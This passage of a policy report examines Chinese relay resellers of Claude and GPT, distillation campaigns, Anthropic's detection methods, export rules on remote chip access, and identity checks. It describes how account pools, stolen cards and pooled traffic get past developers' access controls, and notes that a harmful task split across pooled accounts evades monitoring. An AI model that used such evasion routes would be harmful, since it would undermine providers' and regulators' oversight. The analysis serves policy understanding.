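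This explains why the regulator did not give the most attention to the largest campaigns. Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the roughly 190 million exchanges, but Anthropic does not accuse it of forwarding its customers' requests. Xiaomi is harder to explain, since it allegedly sent users' sessions to Claude too. But many of those users came through international routing services, and Anthropic's examples of Chinese state data all concern Moonshot and DeepSeek.

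### The Cyberspace Administration's probe

The Cyberspace Administration of China licenses AI services, controls transfers of data abroad and can order products off the market without going to court. On September 22, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the agency was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Jing Yang, one of its reporters, added that the agency had summoned all seven companies Anthropic named, then quickly narrowed its focus to these two because of the examples in Anthropic's account. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to assess how serious the leak was.

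The probe lends the allegation some support, because the regulator considered it plausible enough to investigate, but the regulator has published no findings. Beijing can also investigate without conceding that Chinese companies copied American models, because an unlawful transfer of data would be an offence whatever the companies did with the answers. Dellinger suggests that the investigation may have been a conciliatory gesture before President Xi's meeting with President Trump. The timing fits, but police and military files on an American company's servers would be reason enough to investigate.

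According to Stan, the probe was still open as of September 22 and the agency had not decided on any penalty. No outcome appears to have been made public since. On October 30, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations that both companies had used OpenAI's model to get training data after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. Those allegations rest largely on anonymous sources, without public technical evidence, and concern how the companies trained new models, not how they handled customers' requests.

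## Relays that resell Claude and GPT in China

The relays through which Chinese AI companies reached Claude also serve a much larger group of users. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, citing national security, and OpenAI bars the use of ChatGPT there. Chinese users get around these bans through relays, which they call transfer stations (中转站).

Resellers in China offer access to Claude and ChatGPT openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers that advertise on the code-sharing site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. They take payment in yuan and pass each request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. The article reports that about six tenants of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district make a living this way. *How China's Token Resellers Create an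 Anthropic Gray Market*, published by The Information, attributes that count, six of roughly 30 tenants, to one occupant of the building, so it shows how openly people trade but is not a reliable guide to how many do.

### Four layers

In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) divides the market into four layers. He came across the market while working as a software engineer on a gateway that resellers kept abusing.

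1. Account merchants sell accounts with the model developers, and payment cards that foreign billing systems accept.
2. Account pools combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts behind a single API and switch to another account when a developer blocks one.
3. Relays buy access from a pool, put a Chinese-language shop in front of it, handle billing and customer support, and compete on price.
4. End users are individual developers, start-ups and mid-sized software companies, along with some larger buyers who want answers for distillation.

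Many operators run both a pool and a relay. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, also found resellers who buy access wholesale from a relay and repackage it for individuals on Taobao. Most participants deal directly only with their neighbours in the chain. If a developer shuts down one relay, the accounts that supplied it and the customers it served remain, and Qian writes that a new relay can take its place within hours.

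Qian lists several sources of the cheap accounts, including free credits intended for new customers, unused allowances that their owners resell, discounts meant for companies or universities, and flat-rate subscriptions that several people share. Shared subscriptions explain much of the discount. A top Claude subscription costs $200 a month, and a heavy user can use far more than $200 would buy through the API, where Anthropic charges by the token. Other accounts are paid for with stolen or fraudulent cards and cost the operator almost nothing. Qian could not establish what share of the accounts these make up.

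Pools also hold accounts with consumer products built on the leading models, such as coding tools. The company behind the tool then pays for usage it never meant to give away, and the buyer may get genuine Claude with the tool's system prompt attached. That prompt could easily make the endpoint fail a fingerprint test.

### What 425 yuan buys

Lenhard's example is a package on a price-comparison site that offered $3,333 of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the package costs $61, so each dollar spent buys about $55 of usage. Lenhard mistakenly gives the rate as about $0.13 of usage for every $1 spent, which would mean paying more than seven times the official price.

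The table sets this beside other prices from the two investigations, at the same exchange rate.

| Offer | Yuan per dollar of official usage | Share of the official price |
|---|---|---|
| Official price | 7 | 100% |
| Usual relay price, according to Qian | 1 | 14% |
| Tenth-cheapest of 49 relays that Lenhard tracks | 0.41 | 5.9% |
| Cheapest of the 49 | 0.15 | 2.2% |
| The 425-yuan package | 0.13 | 1.8% |

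These are prices for credit, and the relay's operator controls how quickly it runs out. The software Lenhard describes multiplies the cost of each request by a factor the operator sets. With a factor of two, $3,333 of credit would cover only $1,667 of real usage, and the effective price would double to 0.26 yuan per dollar. A coding agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and the developer normally charges very little for the part it has already processed. If a relay keeps switching accounts, its customers lose that discount and pay full price for the same text repeatedly. The CISPA audit suggests that some relays may also answer with a cheaper model.

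Chinese developers call the business "one fish, three meals". An operator earns first from reselling access, then from swapping models and inflating token counts, and finally from the saved conversations. A session with a coding agent makes good training material because it contains the user's code, the model's work on it and often the user's confirmation that the result was right. Several developers say the real profit comes from the logs and that cheap access only attracts customers. In May, Qian could not verify that operators systematically sell logs. Anthropic has since alleged that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which supports the claim that a trade exists but doesn't show how many relays take part. A programmer who buys the 425-yuan package should still assume that the operator can read and keep an employer's code.

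Lenhard found three motives among buyers: low prices, access from a blocked country, and distillation. His evidence for the third includes posts on the forum V2EX, where an anonymous participant called distillation a business worth billions of yuan but declined to name any Chinese company. These posts are gossip from people with an interest in making the trade sound lucrative. Large companies are probably a small share of ordinary customers. 新智元's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, explains that they rarely use relays because they fear leaking core code and business plans and have other routes, such as foreign subsidiaries.

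### Counting servers from outside

The security company Team Cymru tried to measure the market by scanning the internet for relay servers. It confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a developer or a court that persuaded one host to act would remove at most that share.

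The count depends on what the scan could recognise. Of the first 10,867 servers, 9,456 ran one open-source program, 1,353 ran its predecessor by the same developer, and 58 ran something else. Lenhard reports that almost every relay he examined ran on one of two other programs. Both findings can be right if the scan looked for traces of particular software, or if the programs Lenhard found run the shops while those Team Cymru found run the pools behind them. In either case, the scan probably missed many relays.

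The count also includes servers that sell nothing. Cimpanu (2026) points out in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that the same kind of gateway has ordinary corporate uses, such as saving money by storing repeated queries. Some Chinese developers run private relays so that strangers can't read their prompts. One business may also operate dozens of servers. The figure of 80,000 is therefore good evidence that the practice is widespread but a poor estimate of the number of sellers. The rise from 10,867 could come from new relays, a longer search, or both.

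The software itself is better evidence of commercial use. Its latest version can bill each user, turn subscriptions into API access and audit prompts. Its page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell model access through relays, seven that sell residential proxies and two that sell accounts for AI services.

Team Cymru then looked at the traffic of one cluster of 304 relays hosted with a few companies in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to the cluster, uploading about 14 terabytes and downloading more than 7. The relays therefore had users in China, or at least users connecting from there. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4.

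Those 81 gigabytes are less than 1% of what users uploaded to the cluster. The rest may have gone to other developers, to cloud hosts or through further relays. Direct connections to Anthropic are therefore a poor measure of how much of the traffic reached Claude.

The researchers could not read any prompts or replies, so they could not tell distillation from other use. Cimpanu's summary that some clusters "looked like" they were carrying out distillation is about as strong a claim as the data supports. The traffic to Anthropic, with 58 bytes sent for every byte received, could come from large-scale automated querying, but ordinary programming produces the same pattern. For example, a coding agent that sends 40,000 tokens of code and conversation at each step and gets 500 back has a ratio of 80 to 1. A company collecting Claude's reasoning would want long answers, which would lower the ratio.

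The network records also do not show which model a customer ordered, which one produced the reply, or whether the person at the Chinese address was a student or an engineer at a rival developer. Team Cymru shared the addresses with the affected AI providers, which can learn more from them by matching them to accounts.

### Following the payments

Blockchain records are a second source of outside evidence. Transfers of most cryptocurrencies are public, so an analyst can see the amount, the time and the two wallets involved, and can sometimes link a wallet to a known business. The tracing company Chainalysis surveyed 100 relays for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. Blockchain tracing misses payments to the other 60, and payments to the 40 made through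 WeChat or Alipay. The relays in the CISPA audit mostly collected money through those two apps, so blockchain tracing probably covers a small and perhaps unusual part of the trade.

Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after an American developer releases a model. Chainalysis suggests that buyers are hurrying to use the new capabilities, but concedes that its data cannot confirm the cause. Anthropic saw similar behavior in a distillation campaign that it attributes to MiniMax, in which nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

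But WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers in China are also eager to try each new Claude model. Payment records don't show what a purchase was for, so a $60 top-up looks the same whether the buyer is fixing a website or collecting training data. The payment data supports the title of the article's web page, which refers to Chinese services gaining access, but not the article's headline, which refers to a "distillation boom".

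### How Anthropic finds resellers' accounts

The model developer can see the accounts directly. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

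Anthropic first linked the accounts to one another. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching patterns of requests with coordinated timing, which Anthropic took as a sign that somebody was spreading one workload over many accounts. As in the September cases, such links suggest a shared pool but don't identify a particular customer.

Anthropic relied on request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, to link accounts to named companies. It writes that the metadata led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published product plans. In some cases, other companies in the industry saw the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders cannot check the metadata, but it is more specific than the shared payments and timing, and it is hard to attribute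 to a relay's other customers.

The content of requests helps identify distillation in mixed traffic. A single prompt asking Claude to act as a careful data analyst is unremarkable, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at one narrow skill. Qian sees a limit to this monitoring, because someone who splits a harmful task into innocuous parts and sends them through different pooled accounts leaves a much fainter pattern than a distiller or spammer does.

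Anthropic responded in February with classifiers for distillation traffic, tools for detecting coordinated accounts, information sharing with other developers and cloud providers, and stricter checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which resellers had exploited most. The traffic continued, and in 14 days in July Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek, about 80 times DeepSeek's entire February figure. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

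In the spring, Anthropic added a hidden check to its coding tool Claude Code. When a user had set the tool to send requests through another address, the check looked at the computer's time zone. If the time zone was Chinese, the tool made tiny changes to the punctuation of a date line in its instructions, which Anthropic's servers could recognise but a reader would not notice. The security researcher Adnane Khan found the check. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* quotes Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, who called it an experiment from March against unauthorised resellers and distillation, and announced its removal because stronger protections were in place.

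The marker was weak evidence, because users can change their time zone setting and a traveller's laptop may keep the wrong one. The marker could show that a request had probably started in China and passed through an intermediary, but not whose intermediary it was. The secrecy also had a drawback, as Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code after reports of the hidden check, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*.

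In July, Anthropic acted against the ways larger Chinese companies get access to Claude. Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) summarises a Financial Times story in which Ant, the payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for their Claude accounts, which according to 新智元 were in the engineers' own names. Some firms bought Claude through Microsoft's cloud. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms had barred any entity more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, including subsidiaries operating elsewhere.

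Anthropic's enforcement was new. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that Anthropic was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules. 新智元 describes many users losing personal and team accounts without warning from late June. The subsidiaries are easier to act against than the relays in one respect, because a seller can look up the registered name and owners of a company such as Ant. When a cloud host sells Claude, Anthropic depends on the host to identify the customer.

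### Responses in Washington and Beijing

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation, AA26-251A, that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. Two days later, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of relaying requests. Anthropic's September list includes all of these companies except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime.

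The agencies date the campaigns back to at least late 2024 and assess that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, MeriTalk reported. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. That is a much stronger claim than saying distillation happened, and traffic records alone could not establish it because they do not show how much a company's own research contributed to its models.

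WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a summary for American water utilities, notes that the advisory describes relays, or transfer stations, as part of the distillation method, used to get past geographic limits, evade safeguards and undermine traceability. The advisory's recommendations, however, are for the American developers. It advises them to get better at detecting unusual prompts and accounts, share more information with cloud providers and gateways, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the answers are less useful as training data.

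The last recommendation would affect many people who are not distilling anything. Relays mix their customers' requests in the same accounts, so a developer that degrades a suspicious account's answers would also degrade them for students and programmers who share it, without their knowledge. A researcher who bought access through a relay would publish results for a model that its developer had secretly changed, and an auditor who compared the relay with the official API might blame the relay for the difference. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake could also receive degraded answers.

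Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue in Lawfare that the resellers' sales are illegal and that Washington already has the legal tools to pursue them. Chainalysis describes the trade as evasion of US export controls, but 新智元 maintains that using these routes breaks no country's law and is at most a breach of Anthropic's terms, because American controls concentrate on computing power. Malwarebytes reports that the US government did restrict the models themselves on June 12, when it suspended foreign nationals' access on national security grounds, and that those controls have since ended.

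Each position is too simple because the four layers do different things. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud regardless of export rules, so prosecutors would have their clearest case against the account merchants who do it. Someone who shares an honestly purchased subscription has mainly broken a contract, unless export controls apply. 新智元 also overlooks Chinese law, which, as Qian notes, prohibits providing an AI service without a filing and a security assessment.

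Jurisdiction is a greater obstacle than finding an offence. An American court has little power over an operator in Haidian, but it can reach the hosting companies in the United States that rented servers to the 304 relays, as well as American cloud providers and payment firms. Pressure on these companies could raise the relays' costs, though relays are spread over 457 networks, so operators have many places to move to.

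Chinese authorities have tolerated much of the trade. Qian judged in May that Beijing had little desire to stop its developers from using American models, and that most small relays escape punishment while larger ones run a greater risk. But *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that on June 8 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, cautioned developers about leaks, backdoors and illicit trading in users' data at relays for foreign models.

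### The case for access

Qian found professors, students, technology workers, independent developers and hobbyists among the buyers, although most public discussion of relays concerns distillation. Many of them want Claude for writing code. According to WIRED, engineers at several Chinese technology companies prefer it to domestic models, which still trail the leading closed models in independent tests. Qian discloses that she uses Claude from mainland China herself.

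Anthropic's rule depends on where a person is and who owns the company, so a programmer in Beijing does not qualify even with a valid passport and a good credit card. Since April, Anthropic has also required identity documents from some users. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code in the week after the policy was announced, though the co-founder did not know whether the policy was the cause.

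The ban also hurts Anthropic by pushing harmless users into the same pooled accounts as the distillers. Anthropic itself complains that this mixture makes distillation harder to detect. If ordinary users had accounts in their own names, the remaining pooled traffic would be smaller and more suspicious, and those users would no longer have to show their code to an unknown operator.

Price weakens this argument. A lawful account at the official rate would cost seven times as much as a typical relay and more than 50 times as much as the 425-yuan package. Qian describes Chinese research groups and developers as short of capital, so many would presumably stay with the relays. Some of the discount also comes at the expense of people whose cards are stolen and companies that lose trial credits, who have no part in the dispute over access.

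Anthropic's security argument also has some merit. Anthropic cannot tell from a request to fix a database whether the programmer is a civilian or works for the military, and its September account includes a Kimi user with probable military links. But the present arrangement still lets such users in, only without their names. Registered access would give Anthropic an identity to investigate, although a determined buyer could still use someone else's.

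The case for authorised access is strongest for researchers who study the American models. A programmer can switch to Kimi or Qwen and lose some quality, but a researcher measuring GPT's biases needs GPT and needs to know that the model is GPT. Such researchers probably wrote many of the 187 papers in the CISPA audit. They use little computing compared with a distiller, and most work at institutions that could vouch for them. A supervised research programme with spending limits would serve them better than a relay and would reveal little that a published paper does not. The developers would have to permit it and be able to trust the identities applicants gave, and Beijing would have to tolerate it.

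## Identity checks for customers of computing power and of models

A developer that wanted to accept researchers in Beijing but refuse distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, would first have to find out who each applicant was. Governments face the same problem with computing power. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in a data centre abroad, whose owner may know little about the company beyond the name on the contract. Since 2023, researchers and officials have tried to apply to these customers the know-your-customer (KYC) rules used in banking, which require a bank to verify who holds an account and monitor how they use it.

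### The first proposals

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. An exporter loses control of a chip once it ships, but a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. Controls on renting can therefore be more precise than a ban on exports. The checks would apply only above a threshold that the government would adjust as models changed, so most cloud customers would not be affected. Egan and Heim accepted that the scheme would not address every risk from AI and would need other countries' support to keep working.

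On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and collect each one's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal drew on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 that responded to foreign hackers renting American servers and one from October 2023 that dealt with AI.

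The proposal was strictest about foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American cloud capacity and sell it on. It would have made American providers answerable for the checks these resellers ran on their own customers. A provider could have supplied a reseller only if the reseller verified its customers' identities too. The provider would have had to give Commerce a copy of the reseller's procedures on request, and to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix failings.

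Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the duty to report training runs. The 2021 order remained in force, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

Renting computing power therefore stayed largely unrestricted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. Chinese companies made use of this. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia.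 Alibaba and ByteDance trained language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in South-East Asia.

Some identity checks applied before November 2026 as conditions of individual export licences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licences that require the holder to identify and document downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access by third parties. The institute doubts that anyone can verify much of this inside China, where shell companies can hide who benefits. In May 2026, BIS also confirmed that a Chinese-headquartered company's subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). That stopped these companies from buying the chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence, but the subsidiaries could still rent access to them.

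### The threshold of 12 million

The rule that closed most of this gap, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies a significant volume of computing power. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea.

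The restriction can apply to a data centre in any country. A site in Norway falls under it if it rents to a Shenzhen company, but not if it rents only to Norwegians. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) wrongly describes the restriction as one on data centres in the embargoed countries.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced. A chip's TPP is 2 × the trillions of multiply-and-add steps it can perform per second × the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately.

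Nvidia rates the H100, its leading AI chip of 2023, at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so the TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so a customer crosses the threshold with its 759th H100. Newer chips have higher ratings, so fewer are needed to cross it. The table applies the threshold to several cases, of which the second and third are invented.

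| Arrangement | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, enough to run a compressed Kimi K2.5 | 126,592 | 1% |
| 700 H100s for one Chinese tenant | 11,076,800 | 92% |
| Three linked sites with 300 H100s each for that tenant | 14,241,600 | 119% |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, counted only as H100s | 36,395,200 | 303% |

The limit is strict for anyone who wants to train a large model. A tenant with 758 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed for 90 days, could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, the tenant would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold the 2023 order on AI set for reporting models.

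However, TPP measures speed and does not account for how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for a year without triggering the licence requirement, but renting 800 for one day would exceed the threshold. The first arrangement supplies more than 300 times as much computing.

### Linked data centres

The rule adds together data centres that are linked, because an operator could otherwise try to stay under the threshold by spreading one customer over several buildings. The law firm briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that sites count as linked if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Three sites in the table each hold 4.7 million TPP for the tenant. This would be lawful without a licence if the sites were separate, but together they exceed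 the threshold if such a network links them.

The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance for an honest operator, but it also suggests how a determined tenant could get around the limit. The tenant could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies without putting any of them over the limit. It would have trouble training one large model across ten sites, but it could easily run copies of a finished model at each. Somebody would have to add up the tenant's contracts with all ten operators to notice. Egan and Heim's scheme, in which providers report to the government, is better suited to that than a rule applied to each operator's own sites.

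### How far an operator must look

US export rules define "knowledge" to include being aware of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. The November rule also requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Singapore cloud firm, which rents 800 of them to an Irish company with a parent in Hangzhou. The Malaysian operator has no Chinese customer on its books. But the rule covers "direct or indirect access", and 800 H100s amount to 12.7 million TPP, so the arrangement needs a licence if the operator knows about it. The operator knows if the Singapore firm has told it who the tenant is. It probably also knows, in the legal sense, if engineers regularly log in from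 Hangzhou and it chooses not to ask why. If the Singapore firm has lied convincingly and nothing points to China, the operator has a good defence and the Singapore firm faces the legal risk.

The rule therefore requires an operator to look past its own customer when the facts give it reason to. It relies mainly on what the supplier knew, which leaves more room for argument afterwards than the 2024 proposal, which specified the details each reseller had to collect. It also favours tenants who hide well, since a careful shell company gives the operator no warning signs. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips, and a seller would have learned little about that risk from an address in Singapore.

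Morrison Foerster also describes a "see-through" provision, which covers hardware rather than customers. Export rules normally exempt a foreign-made product whose American content is below a certain share. Under the new control, a covered American chip stays covered even inside a foreign-made server, if the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

Checking who owns a tenant is not always enough, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, could rent chips for ranking videos and use the same chips to train a language model, and an ownership check would give the same result for both uses. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know what the tenant is running, so it must monitor the machines or trust the tenant's word.

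### Chips that change use, and chips that never leave America

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence, even if that party had no role in the original sale. Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

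Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports. BIS may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

BIS's power to do all this is less certain. The bureau has traditionally regulated the movement of goods, and a remote login is not a shipment, as the technology site Gear Live points out. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access, but the Senate had not voted on it by the summer. The November rule avoids this problem by attaching the duty to the chips, which are goods, and taking into account what the recipient will do with them. Morrison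 Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deals contestable. Wiley Rein thinks the rule substantially narrows the older position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

A rule about exports also does little to control chips that stay in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in America and use them from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's purpose as preventing circumvention through data centres "in third countries". The chips would give a Chinese developer the same computing power in Texas as in Johor, although American authorities can inspect a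 site in Texas or demand its records, which they cannot easily do in Johor.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The November rule exempts small customers and depends on where a company has its headquarters. Five months earlier, on June 12, Commerce had tried a much blunter control, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality at that scale, so everyone lost access, including Americans. Malwarebytes reported that the controls have since ended.

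Little of the information Anthropic held about its accounts could establish a person's nationality. A payment card shows where a bank issued it, and an internet address shows roughly where a connection appears to start. Neither distinguishes an American in Berlin from a German, or a French student in Boston from an American classmate. Even an identity document might not have been enough. American states issue driving licences to foreign residents, and a foreign passport does not always mark its holder as a foreigner for this purpose, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens.

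Business customers make the task even harder. A company that gives Claude to 5,000 employees would have had to report the nationality of each one, and Anthropic would have had to trust the report. In the clinic example from the start of this report, Anthropic does not know that the patient exists. It could have learned her nationality only if the clinic had asked her and the app company, the gateway and the cloud host had each passed on her answer. Requiring patients to show a passport to move an appointment would be absurd, and in some places it might be unlawful discrimination.

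The case is the best available evidence of what happens when a government imposes an identity rule before anyone has built the means to follow it. The only way to comply was to exclude the people the order was not meant to affect. A rule based on where a company has its headquarters is easier to follow, because companies have registration documents and owners, and there are far fewer companies than people. It is also easier to evade, because forming a new company is much faster than changing nationality.

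### Identity documents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The developers' own checks are narrower than the June order. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for customers that want its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation submits a government identity document from a country that OpenAI serves, and an outside company, Persona, examines it. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

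Anthropic, which also uses Persona, started asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. A user may have to photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's help page, the request can appear when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. OpenAI therefore checks customers before giving them access, while Anthropic can demand documents from existing users whose accounts have attracted attention.

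Both checks establish that a real person with a real document stands behind the account, but not who employs that person, who pays, or who will read the answers. For example, Anthropic's terms bar a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary, but an employee of that subsidiary may hold a valid Singaporean passport. Anthropic needs company registers and invoices to check ownership, and internet addresses, which a residential proxy can falsify, to check location.

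The table compares the four checks.

| Check | Who has to verify | Whose identity | The customer's own customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rule proposed in 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Every foreign account holder | The reseller verifies them |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers and data centre operators | Tenants and their parent companies | The rule covers them if the supplier knows, or avoids knowing |
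| OpenAI, from April 2025 | OpenAI, through Persona | One person per organisation | No check |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Anthropic, through Persona | Selected users | No check |

### The person behind the wrapper

In the clinic's supply chain, a developer's identity check would cover only the company that holds the account. If the app company buys directly from OpenAI, one of its employees shows an identity document, and the company can then serve 400 clinics without anyone verifying their staff or patients. If it buys through a gateway, OpenAI may check the gateway's employee instead, and may never learn the app company's name.

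This does little harm where the product is narrow. An assistant that only moves appointments is of no use to a distiller or a hacker. The danger comes from intermediaries that pass on general access to the model, as gateways and relays do, because their customers can ask for anything. A sensible rule would therefore put the duty on companies that resell open-ended access and exempt those that build a limited product. The 2024 proposal did roughly this for cloud computing by singling out resellers.

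Banks have long dealt with a similar arrangement. A small bank without an office in New York sends its customers' dollar payments through an account at a larger bank there. The larger bank examines the small bank's controls, watches for odd payments and can ask who is behind one, but it does not normally verify each customer. A gateway to AI models could similarly verify its customers, keep their names, and attach a stable code for each one to every request. The developer could then block an abusive customer or ask the gateway about them without holding every customer's documents. OpenAI's optional codes for end users already separate users from one another, but the company that assigns the codes is not obliged to know who the users are.

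A relay could defeat the arrangement by inventing a code for each request and using account merchants who pay strangers to show their faces and documents. Checks still make this more expensive. Anthropic attributed 5,380 accounts to Moonshot's relayed requests, and if a verified account cost $20 more than an unverified one (an invented figure), replacing them all would cost about $108,000 more. A company that trains large models could easily afford that. It would be harder for a small relay that loses accounts every week, which would also have to keep finding new people because OpenAI lets each document verify only one organisation every 90 days.

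There is little public evidence on whether the checks have worked. DeepSeek used Claude heavily in July 2026, three months after Anthropic began asking for documents. Anthropic checks only some users, so the case shows that partial checks did not stop a determined buyer, but it shows little about what checking every account would do.

### Objections to the checks

The most serious objection to checks on individuals is privacy. Collections of passport photographs attract thieves, and people whose photographs are stolen cannot change their faces. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a break-in at a contractor had exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Identity checks for a language model can also link a person's legal name to everything they have asked, including questions about their health, debts or employer. A verification company can reduce the risk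 by deleting the images and telling the developer only whether the person passed, but it cannot remove the link between the name and the account if the developer must identify users when the police ask.

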